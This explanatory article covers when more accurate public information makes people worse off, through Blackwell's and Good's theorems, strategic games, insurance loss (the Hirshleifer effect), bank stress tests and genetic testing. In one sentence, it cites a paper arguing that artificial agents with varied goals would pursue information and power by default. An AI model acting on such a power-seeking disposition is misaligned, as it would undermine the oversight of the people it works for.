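# When more accurate public information makes people worse off: strategic responses, coordination failures and information design

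## What counts as better information, and why does it never hurt a lone decision maker?

The value of information, a subject studied in statistics, economics and philosophy, is what a person gains by learning something before making a choice. For somebody who acts alone, free information never lowers the expected payoff, because that person can always ignore it. This guarantee no longer holds once people respond to one another. An accurate forecast or bank report changes how everyone who sees it behaves, and those changes can leave them worse off than they would have been without it.

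### States, signals and accuracy

A *state* is the uncertain fact that matters to payoffs, such as whether a mountain road is open or closed. A *signal* is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state, such as a radio report on the road. With only two states, a signal's *accuracy* is the probability that it matches the true state. Suppose a driver thinks the two states are equally likely and hears a report that is 90% accurate whether the road is open or closed. She earns 1 for the right choice (the road if it is open, the detour if it is closed) and 0 for the wrong one. Her expected payoff is 0.5 without the report and 0.9 with it. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that the expected payoff in this problem always equals the accuracy.

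How much a person should believe a report depends on both its accuracy and the *prior*, the probability the person gave each state before the signal came. Suppose a medical test is right 95% of the time and one person in a hundred has the condition. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, someone who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having it.

Many uncertain facts are quantities, such as the depth of snow on the road, which a gauge measures with some error. If the error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the signal's *precision* is one divided by the error's variance, so a gauge with an error variance of 4 has a precision of one quarter. Suppose the driver must guess the depth, her loss is the square of her mistake, and her prior is also normal with a variance of 4. Her expected loss is then one divided by the sum of the precisions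 of her prior and the gauge, which is 4 with no gauge, 2 with this gauge, and 1 with a gauge three times as precise.

### Blackwell's ordering

The statistician David Blackwell gave the standard way to rank signals. One signal is at least as good as another if the other can be produced from it by adding noise. Economists call the noisy version a *garbling*. Suppose the radio announcer tosses two coins before reading out the 90%-accurate report and reverses the report if both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time. Listeners then hear the truth with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so a 70%-accurate report is a garbling of a 90%-accurate one. More generally, if two reports each err equally often in both states, reversing the more accurate one with the right probability produces the less accurate one. Adding independent error to the snow gauge's reading also garbles it,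 and its precision falls because the variances add.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked in Blackwell's sense. For example, one radio station might never report a closure falsely but miss half of the real ones, while another never reports an open road falsely but reports a closure on half of the mornings when the road is open. If open and closed are equally likely, both stations are right three times in four. Suppose the detour is worth 0. A driver who gains 1 on an open road and loses 10 on a closed one gets an average of 0.25 with the second station and nothing with the first. A driver who gains 10 and loses 1 does better with the first station, averaging 4.75 rather than 4.5. The clearest cases of harmful information are therefore those where the harmful signal is more informative than the harmless one in Blackwell's sense. Otherwise, a sceptic can argue that the signal was just poorly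 suited to the decision.

Blackwell's theorem links this ordering to payoffs. One signal is at least as useful as another for every prior and every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original. He proved the converse only for two states and remarked that nobody knew whether it held in general. The statisticians Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

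### The imitation argument

One half of the theorem, that better information never hurts a lone decision maker, takes only a few lines to prove, and *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) gives a particularly simple proof. Suppose Ann has the better signal, Bob has a garbling of it, and each faces the same decision problem alone.

1. Write P(s | θ) for the probability that Ann sees s when the state is θ, and N(t | s) for the probability that the noise turns her s into Bob's t. In state θ, Bob sees t with probability Σₛ N(t | s) P(s | θ).
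2. Bob follows his best plan, which tells him what to do for each t.
3. Ann can copy him. When she sees s, she draws a t with the probabilities N(t | s), using coins or dice, and does what Bob's plan prescribes for that t.
4. In every state she now takes each action exactly as often as he does, so her expected payoff equals his. Her own best plan can only match or beat the copy.

In the road example, Ann has the 90% report and can always match Bob's 0.7 by tossing two coins and reversing the report if both land heads. She does better by following the report as it is. The argument also covers the choice between a signal and no signal, since having no signal is equivalent to having one so heavily garbled that t is independent of s.

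Philosophers call that last case Good's theorem, after a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces forerunners of the theorem to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The guarantee holds only on average. The 90% report is wrong on one morning in ten, and a driver who would have guessed right without it may well regret having listened. Extra information may also bring no gain. For the driver with the 0-or-1 payoffs, a second, independent report adds nothing if both reports are 75% accurate. When they agree, she does what she would have done anyway, and when they disagree, she is back to even odds. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest factor by which information can multiply a decision maker's payoff. For the buyer of a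 used car that is equally likely to be good or bad, a perfect inspection can at most double the expected payoff, as long as no payoff is negative.

Ann's copying trick rests on three conditions. First, the signal must be free, with money, time and attention all counted as costs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which uses Good's theorem to argue that agents with very different goals would all seek information, grants that information is almost never literally free. Second, Ann must be able to ignore what she learns, which an employer with a legal duty to act on any known hazard cannot do. Third, nobody else can react to her being better informed. Step 4 moves from "the same actions in every state" to "the same payoff", which is valid only if nothing else changes. In games, the proof fails at this step. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted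 claim that informed decisions are always at least as good "clearly false", and traces the problem to presuppositions of this sort.

Ann also has one stable set of preferences, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected payoff. Some lone decision makers who depart from these assumptions do lose by learning. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person whose preferences shift over time and who consumes something that may do harm later. Such a person may sensibly choose not to learn the exact risk, because a reassuring figure would lead later selves to overindulge. In their model, every equilibrium with such chosen ignorance leaves all of the person's successive selves better off than full learning does. This is barely an exception to the rule that information never hurts a lone decision maker, since those selves behave like several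 people reacting to one another.

Information can also hurt someone who misreads it. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer 2023) gives the example of a gamble that pays 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one, where the two states are initially equally likely. The gamble is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is above 60%. Good news should raise that probability to about 56%, so someone who reasons correctly still declines and earns 0. Someone who overreacts and raises it to 62.5% accepts, so seeing the signal makes them about 1.7 worse off on average. People who underreact never do worse than they would with no information, but they can do worse with a better signal than with a poorer one. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also does not extend to people who hold ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, at least under the plausible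 existing theories of how they should choose.

### When a signal reaches several people

A *private signal* is one that only one person sees, such as an investor's own research into a company. A *public signal* is one that everyone sees, that everyone knows everyone sees, and so on without end, such as a loudspeaker announcement in a crowded hall. Philosophers and game theorists call information shared in this way *common knowledge*, which requires more than everyone knowing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that no one else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows.

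An announcement can change behaviour even if it tells each listener nothing new about the facts. In a puzzle from the same entry, two people at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, which both can already see, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that the other would have reached for a napkin at once if she had seen only clean faces. Each therefore concludes that their own face is messy, and both reach for napkins at the second ring.

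To predict what a group will do with a signal, economists look for an *equilibrium*, which is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. There may be several. For example, if a couple lose each other in a four-storey department store, both going to the second floor is an equilibrium, and so is both going to any other floor.

Which equilibria exist can depend on whether a fact is common knowledge. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game, two people would profit from a joint venture if conditions are right, but anyone who enters it alone loses more than the venture could have earned. When conditions are right, their computers automatically exchange confirmations, and confirmations of the confirmations, until a message is lost. In equilibrium, neither person ever goes ahead, however many messages have arrived. If it were common knowledge that conditions were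 right, going ahead together would be an equilibrium.

Much depends on whether people's actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Actions are *strategic complements* if each person wants to do more when others do more, as with shops that raise their prices after a rival has raised its own. They are *strategic substitutes* if each person wants to do less when others do more, as with boats that stay in port when the fishing ground is crowded. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, classify firms' actions by whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers the extra profit its rivals would make from playing slightly more aggressively themselves. Prices and quantities can each be either complements or substitutes, depending on the shape of demand.

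### Three meanings of "more information", and three kinds of loser

Blackwell's ordering covers only one of the changes that people call more information, a *more precise signal*. The facts being forecast and the available actions stay the same, and the forecast becomes more accurate, say going from 70% to 90% accuracy.

Having a *longer list of known options* is different from knowing more about conditions. A driver who discovers a back road gains an option but learns nothing about whether the pass is open. If she is the only driver, this cannot make her worse off either, since she can keep to her old route. Research on road traffic calls the routes a driver knows her "information set", so learning about a new route makes the set bigger. In game theory, however, an information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, so Berker and colleagues model extra information as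 splitting such sets into smaller ones. Calling the traffic concept "known routes" avoids confusion between the two.

Better information can also mean a *wider audience*. The same signal, no more precise than before, reaches more people or becomes public. For example, a road report that used to go only to lorry dispatchers might be broadcast on the radio. The dispatchers learn nothing more about the road, but drivers now have the same report and know that the dispatchers have it.

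The imitation argument covers only the person who receives the signal, so it matters who is worse off. It may be *the receivers* themselves, which is the surprising case. It may be *everyone together*, meaning that *welfare* falls, where welfare is the average expected payoff of everyone in the model, calculated before any signal arrives. Or it may be *outsiders*, who get no new information but are affected by the choices of those who do. Outsiders can lose even when Blackwell's theorem holds for the person who acts. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example with one person who acts and another who only cares about the result. If the actor knows nothing, she picks the option that the other prefers, and the other's payoff is about 0.71. If she learns the state, she switches to what is best for herself, and the other's payoff drops to 0.

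One change can affect these groups in opposite directions. Suppose 10 out of 100 drivers get a better traffic forecast and save five minutes each, but their new routes delay each of the other 90 by one minute. The receivers gain, the outsiders lose, and welfare falls by 0.4 minutes per driver. If the delay were only half a minute, the outsiders would still lose, but welfare would rise slightly.

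## How can accurate information harm people who react to one another?

Ann's copying trick can fail in a game because the other players may behave differently once they know she is better informed or once they have the same information themselves.

### A game in which both players lose by learning the state

In an invented example, two fishing crews share a stock of fish. The fish are equally likely to spawn on the north bank (state A) or the south bank (state B). Each crew chooses between leaving the spawning fish alone (C), trawling the north bank (X) and trawling the south bank (Y). A crew that trawls the bank where the fish are spawning gains 1 compared with choosing C, but depletes the shared stock, which lowers the other crew's payoff by 3. A crew that trawls the empty bank gets −4 and does the other crew no harm.

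| A crew's own choice | Other crew makes the suited pick | Other crew does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Suited pick | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| Unsuited pick | −4 | −4 |

Without information, C is *dominant*: it is a crew's best choice whatever the other crew does. If the other crew plays C, C yields 3, while trawling either bank yields 4 or −4 with equal probability, for an average of 0. If the other crew trawls a bank, C averages 1.5, trawling the other bank averages 0, and trawling the same bank averages −1.5. Both crews therefore play C and get 3 each.

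If both crews learn the state, both make the suited pick, because it always yields 1 more than C, and each gets 1. A crew that ignored the news and still chose C would get 0, because the other crew would be trawling. The payoff of 3 depended on the other crew holding back, which it did only because it didn't know where the fish were.

An imperfect signal can do even more damage. Suppose a public report that is correct with probability q places the fish in the north. Neither crew will trawl the south bank, since that risks losing at least 4 in the more likely state to gain 1 in the other. Compared with C, trawling north gains 1 if the report is right and loses 7 if it is wrong, because the crew gets −4 instead of 3. A crew therefore gains by following the report if q > 7(1 − q), or q > 7/8. Below 7/8, both crews play C and each gets 3. Above it, both follow the report and each gets q × 1 +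 (1 − q) × (−4) = 5q − 4.

Raising the accuracy from 85% to 90% thus cuts each crew's payoff from 3 to 0.5, even though the 85% report is just the 90% report with noise added. If only one crew followed the 90% report, it would average 3.2, slightly better than 3. But the other crew follows it too, which lowers the first crew's payoff by 3 nine times in ten, or by 2.7 on average. The worst accuracy is just above 7/8, where the payoff is about 0.4. Beyond that, more accuracy helps because the crews make fewer wasted trips, but even a perfect report raises the payoff only to 1.

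If only one crew knows the state, and the other crew is aware of this, the uninformed crew still cannot do better than C.

| Who knows the state | First crew's payoff | Second crew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Only the first crew | 4 | 0 |
| Only the second crew | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A crew always gains 1 by learning the state, whether or not the other crew knows it. Each crew would so pay up to 1 for a survey of the banks, although both would be better off if nobody could survey them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Rivals in a technology race may face one too.

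Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied such situations from the position of a "maven", who has relevant information but does not play. They defined the "inducible set" as all the outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by passing on information, and used this set to derive a formula for the value of her information. In the fishing game, a marine biologist who knows where the fish are could bring about any row of the table above. Suppose she offers to tell one crew, and threatens to tell only the other if the first refuses to pay. The first crew would pay up to 4, the difference between getting 4 and getting 0. Alternatively, the two crews together would pay her up to 4 not to announce the location publicly, because their combined payoff is 6 if she stays silent and 2 if she announces it.

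### Secret and known information

In the fishing game, the ignorant crew plays C whether or not it realises that the other is informed. Such awareness matters a great deal in a game from the economist Martin Osborne's textbook. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives the payoffs in full, and Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* compares three versions of the game.

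Player 1 can be cautious, which always gives her a payoff of 1, or trusting, which gives her 2 if player 2 picks option L and 0 otherwise. If she is trusting, L gives him 2 in both states. His other two options are bets on the state, each giving him 3 in one state and 0 in the other. If she is cautious, all his payoffs are smaller (one-third as large in Liu's version).

| What player 2 knows | Player 2's payoff | Player 1's payoff |
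|---|---|---|
| Not the state | 2 | 2 |
| The state, and player 1 knows that he knows | 1 | 1 |
| The state, but player 1 thinks he doesn't know | 3 | 0 |

An uninformed player 2 picks L because it gives him 2, while a bet on the state averages only 1.5, so player 1 can safely trust him. An informed player 2 always wins his bet, so he never picks L. If player 1 knows he is informed, she becomes cautious and both end up worse off. If she doesn't know, she keeps trusting him, and he gets 3 while she gets nothing. He can't solve the problem by promising to ignore what he has learned, since he would get 3 instead of 2 by breaking the promise.

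Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that examples like this compare the equilibria of two different games. He argued that the two situations should be compared within one larger game that contains both. He then proved that a player whose information improves, while everyone else's stays the same, cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

Osborne's game shows why. Suppose player 2 is informed with probability r, and player 1 knows r but cannot tell whether he is informed. Trusting him gives her 2(1 − r) on average, so she trusts him if r is below one half. He then gets 3 if he is informed and 2 if he isn't. If r is above one half, she is cautious, and he gets 1 if informed and two thirds if not. Either way he does better informed, because player 1 has to treat both cases alike and he can always act as if he knew nothing. But a rise in r from below one half to above it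 can hurt him, because it changes what player 1 believes about him. Ann's copying trick therefore still works for information held in secret. Neyman's theorem does not cover public announcements, since they change what everyone knows.

Some people hold a range of probabilities for an event rather than a single one. Free information can hurt them even when they act alone, so keeping what they learn secret from others does not protect them. In a second game that Liu describes, players of this kind judge each option by its worst case, and one of them does worse after learning more, even if the other never finds out.

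Wheeler concludes that player 2 would be rational to turn down free information about the state if player 1 would know he had it. But this works only if player 1 can see that he has turned it down. If he could look in secret, he would gain by looking, whatever she did. She would expect him to look, so she would be cautious, and he would get 1 instead of 2.

Wheeler's other example is the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers stay away because they know the dealer can tell good cars from bad. Suppose half the cars are good, worth 8 to the dealer and 10 to a buyer, and half are bad, worth 0 to the dealer and 2 to a buyer. Suppose also that buyer and dealer split the gains from any sale evenly.

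- If neither can tell the cars apart, every car sells for 5, and each side gains 1 per car on average.
- If the buyer knows that the dealer can tell, good cars go unsold. The dealer wants at least 8 for one, but at that price he would sell the bad cars too, and an average car is worth only 6 to the buyer. Bad cars sell for 1, and each side's average gain falls to 0.5.
- If the dealer can tell but the buyer doesn't realise it, the buyer still offers 5. The dealer sells only the bad cars and gains 2.5 on average, while the buyer loses 1.5.
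- If both can tell, good cars sell for 9 and bad ones for 1, and each side gains 1 again.

In this market, public information does no harm, and an informed dealer does better by sharing what he knows than by keeping it to himself. In practice, dealers do this by certifying their cars and backing the certificates with warranties. *On Information Controls* (Gu and Zhang, 2026) makes the more general point that a player can gain by giving private information to a rival.

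### How common is the harm?

Information can produce almost any pattern of gains and losses. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which it benefits everyone, only the person who receives it, only the person who doesn't, or nobody. Borm (1988) studied two-person conflicts in which one player learns the outcome of a chance event, and showed that the informed and uninformed players can rank different types of information in any order the definitions allow.

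One of the simplest cases in which information hurts both players is a guessing game that *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) credits to Bassan and colleagues. Two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best by naming the opposite colour, so one of them always wins $6 and each averages $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. They end up worse off because the information leads them to make the same choice, rather than to hold back as the fishing crews did.

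In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) studied the marginal value of information, meaning the value of a small change in information. They proved that, leaving aside exceptional cases, this value can be negative in every game unless one limits in advance which features of the game may change. Their standard example is a game in which moving first is an advantage. Seeing the first player's move makes the second player worse off, because the first player can then commit to a move that the second has to adapt to.

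### Games in which better information is safe

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Under mild conditions, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. A player who becomes better informed can still use her old strategy. Its guarantee holds even if her opponent knows exactly what she has learned and reacts to it, so her opponent's knowing that she is informed cannot hurt her.

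Marcin Pęski proved a counterpart of Blackwell's theorem for zero-sum games. When the players' signals are independent given the state, a change in information is good for a player in every finite zero-sum game if and only if it leaves her at least as well informed as before, and her opponent no better informed, in Blackwell's sense. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend this result to signals and actions that can vary continuously. A public signal, which informs both players, can help one and hurt the other, but the gain equals the loss, so total welfare stays the same.

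Bassan and colleagues point out that this exception requires the players to have common beliefs. Suppose two people bet 1 unit each at even odds, and each thinks they have a 70% chance of winning. Each expects to gain 0.4 units. If they learned the result in advance, there would be no bet, so both would rather not know, even though the bet only transfers money between them.

In a *common-interest game*, all players receive the same payoff. If they become better informed, they can still follow their old plan, so their best plan cannot get worse. That best plan is also an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by deviating alone would raise everyone's payoff, and the plan would not be the best. Better information therefore never lowers the payoff in the *best* equilibrium. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) reports that Lehrer,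 Rosenberg and Shmaya used this highest equilibrium payoff to compare signals in two-player games.

Better information can make people worse off if they don't reach the best equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to meet at either the beach or the cinema, and sun and rain are equally likely. Meeting at the place that suits the weather is worth 10 to each, meeting at the other place is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. Without a forecast, always meeting at the beach is an equilibrium worth 6 to each on average, and so is always meeting at the cinema. With a perfect public forecast, the best equilibrium is worth 10. But the friends could also end up going to the cinema in the sun and the beach in the rain, which is worth only 2. This is an equilibrium too, because neither wants to turn up somewhere alone. Friends who can talk would avoid it, but larger groups may find it harder to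 change a bad habit together.

These two exceptions also determine what an informed person would choose to reveal. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) studies a sender who commits in advance to a rule for what to tell a receiver. In equilibrium, the sender reveals everything if their payoffs are the same and nothing if their payoffs are exactly opposed.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a broader class of safe games, which includes Blackwell's lone decision maker. In these games, once the players have the better information, one feasible combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. No player can gain by moving away from it, so it is an equilibrium. Any payoffs the players can reach with poorer information are also feasible with better information, so no equilibrium under poorer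 information can be better for anyone. The fishing game is not in this class, because each crew does best when it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

The condition is also provably necessary, though in a limited sense. If a range of feasible payoffs (technically, a convex polyhedron) has no combination that is best for everyone, then some game with that range has a player who prefers an equilibrium under poorer information to every equilibrium under better information. Other games with the same range may have no such player.

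### Ranking signals for games

Some signals contain no facts about payoffs and only help people coordinate, as a traffic light does. Gossner's *Comparison of information structures* (2000) ranks such signals for games whose payoffs everybody already knows. One way of sending signals is richer than another if it makes possible every equilibrium that the other does, and the test for this resembles Blackwell's garbling. Richer signals may add bad equilibria as well as good ones, but they do not remove the old ones. For example, if all other drivers ignore a traffic light, a driver gains nothing by obeying it, so ignoring the light remains an equilibrium. News about the fish is different, because a crew gains by acting on it even if the other crew ignores it.

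Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, rank public forecasters who know something about the state. In their opening example, two rock bands must each play either today or tomorrow, and a storm is due on one of those days. If both know when the storm will come, both play on the dry day and earn $1 million each. The payoffs also imply that if neither knows and they settle on different days, which is an equilibrium, each earns $2.6 million or loses $100,000 with equal probability, an average of $1.25 million. A perfect public forecast then costs each band $250,000 on average. But if each band picks its day by tossing a coin, which is also an equilibrium, each averages only $800,000, and the same forecast gains them $200,000 each.

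A forecaster usually can't choose which equilibrium will follow its announcement. Lagziel and colleagues therefore say that one forecaster dominates another only if, in every game, it can produce exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes as any announcement the other could make. If forecasters may randomise their announcements, and the players' own information never makes it common knowledge that some states are impossible, one forecaster dominates another if and only if it can tell apart every pair of states that the other can. A better-informed forecaster is therefore at least as useful in games too, provided it is free to announce less than it knows.

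## How can a forecast destroy insurance?

The fishing crews lost because news about the fish ended their restraint. News can also hurt people who are not competing for anything, by stopping them from sharing a risk. Nobody can insure a house that is already on fire, and if everyone could foresee which houses would burn, the owners of those houses could not insure them either. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) is an early paper on this problem, which economists now call the *Hirshleifer effect*.

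### Two farmers and a forecast

Suppose two farmers each have a utility equal to the square root of what they consume. One will harvest 4 sacks of grain and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to get the harvest. A farmer who bears this risk alone has an expected utility of ½ × √4 = 1. If the two agree in advance to share the harvest equally, each consumes 2 sacks for certain and has a utility of √2, about 1.41.

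Now suppose a public forecast of accuracy q names the lucky farmer before the two have agreed on anything. They can still trade, but the forecast changes the terms. Without it, a fair price for a contract that delivers one sack if the named farmer's crop succeeds would be half a sack, paid whether or not the crop succeeds. After a 90% forecast, anyone who sold the contract at that price would lose 0.4 sacks on average, so the price rises to 0.9. In general, the named farmer's uncertain harvest is worth 4q sacks and the other's is worth 4(1 − q), and each farmer can exchange their harvest for that amount for certain. Each farmer is equally likely to be named, so expected utility before the forecast is ½√(4q) + ½√(4(1 − q)), which simplifies to √q + √(1 − q).

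| Accuracy of forecast | Named farmer consumes | Other farmer consumes | Expected utility | Certain consumption worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.38 | 1.92 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The farmer named in the forecast welcomes it once it arrives, but both farmers would prefer beforehand that there be no forecast. Unlike in the fishing game, every improvement in accuracy does harm, and most of the loss comes as the forecast approaches certainty. Each farmer would give up as much as 1 of the 2 insured sacks to prevent a perfect forecast. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state before they traded.

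A farmer can't protect herself by ignoring the forecast, as Ann could, because the people she trades with have heard it too and will no longer offer the old price. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, describe this as one budget splitting into several, one for each possible forecast. The farmer can no longer agree to consume less if the forecast is good for her in exchange for consuming more if it is bad.

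The figures assume that many farmers are in each position, so those with good news can shop around. Two farmers on their own might still agree to split the harvest after a weak forecast, because the named farmer would prefer an equal split to no deal as long as the forecast was less than about 71% accurate.

Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off in any such market with a "representative agent", meaning that the whole economy's demand is the same as that of one imaginary person who owns everything. The imaginary person doesn't mind the forecast, even though every real person dislikes it. In the example, the total harvest is 4 sacks with or without the forecast, so an economist who looked only at totals would see no loss.

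### Why people pay for forecasts anyway

Hirshleifer distinguished *foreknowledge*, which is information about something that will become obvious in time, such as next year's weather, from *discovery*, which uncovers facts that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of an alloy. His main point about foreknowledge was that it can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to society.

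In his numerical example, many identical people each have 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 units in state a, which has a probability of 60%, or 80 units in state b. They can trade claims to next year's corn, each valid in only one state. Suppose one person secretly learns which state is coming. He sells his claims for the other state, which only he knows to be worthless, and buys claims for the state that will occur. He then has 333 units instead of 200 in state a, and 200 instead of 80 in state b. His expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21. It rises to 10.88 if he puts all his wealth into the right claims, then publishes what he knows and profits when their price jumps.

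If everybody learns the state at the same time, prices adjust immediately and expected utility stays at 9.54. Public news does no harm here only because the people are identical and had no insurance to lose. A person who learns the state privately gains only at the expense of the people he trades with, so any resources he spends learning it are wasted from society's point of view.

Differences of opinion make the waste worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and shows which horse is fastest, information worth only $5 to society. An owner who is convinced that his horse will win, and expects to make $90 from betting on it, would not pay for the race alone. But several owners, each equally confident in his own horse, would share the cost. Hirshleifer thought this demand for information was probably stronger than the farmers' desire to avoid it.

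### When the harm disappears

If the farmers agree to share before the forecast arrives, each consumes 2 sacks whatever the forecast is. Hirshleifer considered this order more realistic, since people trade all the time and have usually made their arrangements before any particular piece of news arrives. But the agreement has to be binding, because after a 90% forecast the named farmer could get 3.6 sacks by breaking it.

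A forecast can also be worth having because it improves production. Hirshleifer extends his example by letting each person give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 more units next year, in whichever of the two states they choose. Without news, everyone picks state b, where corn is scarce and claims to it fetch more. If they all learn that state a is coming, they switch, and each has 202.5 units next year instead of 200. Secret foreknowledge does not bring even this benefit, because the one person who knows that state a is coming still invests for state b. He can sell the resulting claims at a good price before anyone else realises that they are worthless.

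*Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information* (Eckwert and Zilcha, 2003) treats the value of information as the gain from better decisions minus the loss of insurance. Decisions may have to improve a lot to make up for that loss. In the two-farmer example, both farmers would be as well off with a perfect forecast as with insurance and no forecast only if the forecast let the lucky farmer harvest 8 sacks instead of 4.

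The harm can also vanish if markets are *incomplete*, meaning that people cannot insure some risks even before any news. Gottardi and Rahi give an example with two people, two assets and two risks, which we can call drought and pests. Each risk hurts one person when it helps the other. By trading the assets, the two can cover most of the drought risk but none of the pest risk. Suppose full cover would be worth 10 to each person for drought and 5 for pests, and the assets provide 90% of the benefit of full drought cover. Without news, each person gains 9 from trading.

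- If they learn before trading whether there will be a drought, they can no longer insure against it. But with that question settled, the same two assets are enough to insure fully against pests. Each gains 5, so both are worse off.
- If they learn about pests instead, they lose nothing, because they had no cover against pests anyway. The assets now cover drought fully, so each gains 10 and both are better off.

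Gottardi and Rahi prove that in almost any economy whose markets are incomplete enough and whose people are not too varied, one small change in public information would make everybody better off and another would make everybody worse off. If markets are complete and there is no production, news that arrives before trading cannot raise welfare.

### Bank stress tests

Since the financial crisis of 2008, central banks have run *stress tests*, which estimate how well banks would withstand future shocks. The US Congress requires the Federal Reserve to publish the results but lets it decide how much detail to give, according to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, show how too much detail could stop banks from insuring themselves. (A bad result might also set off a run, which is a separate danger.)

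In the model, a bank owns a risky asset and forgoes a future profit if its cash falls below 1, for example because it cannot repay a debt. It can protect itself by selling the asset for at least 1. The regulator can partly predict what the asset will pay. Assume at first that neither the bank nor the buyers can. Suppose half of all banks have assets with an expected value of 1.3 and half have assets with an expected value of 0.8. If the regulator publishes nothing, every bank can sell at the average, 1.05, and all are safe. If it publishes the expected value of each bank's asset, buyers offer the weak banks only 0.8, so these banks keep their assets and hope the assets pay at least 1.

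In a crisis, withholding all information may not protect the banks. If the expected values of strong and weak banks' assets fall to 1.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.9 and no bank can protect itself by selling. Full disclosure would save the strong half, but the regulator can do better by passing all the strong banks and a randomly chosen half of the weak ones. The assets of the banks that pass are then worth exactly 1 on average, so three-quarters of all banks are safe.

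Insurance is harder to arrange when banks know the value of their own assets. Suppose a bank's asset is worth 1.3 but has a one-in-five chance of falling below 1, which would cost the bank a profit of 0.5. Insurance is then worth 0.1 to the bank, so it will not sell the asset for less than 1.2. If strong banks' assets are worth 1.3 and weak banks' are worth 0.8, disclosing nothing now fails even in normal times, because the strong banks refuse the average price of 1.05. The regulator has to pass only the strong banks and a quarter of the weak ones, which raises the price to 1.2. Goldstein and Leitner find that regulators generally need to disclose more when banks have this private knowledge.

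Nobody has measured how much insurance real stress tests destroy. Market prices react to the results, so investors learn something new from them. But Goldstein and Leitner point out that regulators often combine disclosure with other measures, which makes the costs and benefits of disclosure hard to isolate. When the US ran its 2009 tests, for example, the government also guaranteed capital to banks that could not raise it privately.

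### Genetic tests

A test for an inborn disease can destroy insurance for patients, as the forecast did for the farmers. Friedman's *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off* discusses a test that reveals who was born with a bad heart. Before the test exists, people can insure against having a bad heart, along with other misfortunes. Once insurers can see the results, they will charge people with bad hearts the full expected cost of their condition.

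Hiding the results from insurers may not save the insurance either. People with bad results will buy a lot of cover and people with good results will buy little, which raises the premium and drives away more healthy people. Economists call this *adverse selection*, the same problem that kept good cars off Akerlof's used-car market.

Some American states have nevertheless tightened their rules. California passed a law against genetic discrimination in 2026, according to the ALS Association's *Governor Newsom Signs Landmark Genetic Privacy Act, Protecting Californians from Insurance Discrimination* (2026). From January 2027, Illinois will extend its genetic privacy law to other biological markers of disease, such as those measured by blood tests for Alzheimer's, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*.

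Theory does not settle whether tests whose results only the patient sees do harm overall. Hoy and Polborn (1998), in *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market*, show that people have a reason to get tested if insurers cannot tell who has been. The test's existence changes the premium, and depending on the conditions, everyone may gain, everyone may lose, or some may gain and others lose. In a model by Doherty and Posey, summarised in *Self-Insurance With Genetic Testing Tools*, society benefits from information about people's risk of death when people can act to reduce that risk, only some of them know their risk at the start, and insurers know neither who is informed nor what the tests showed.

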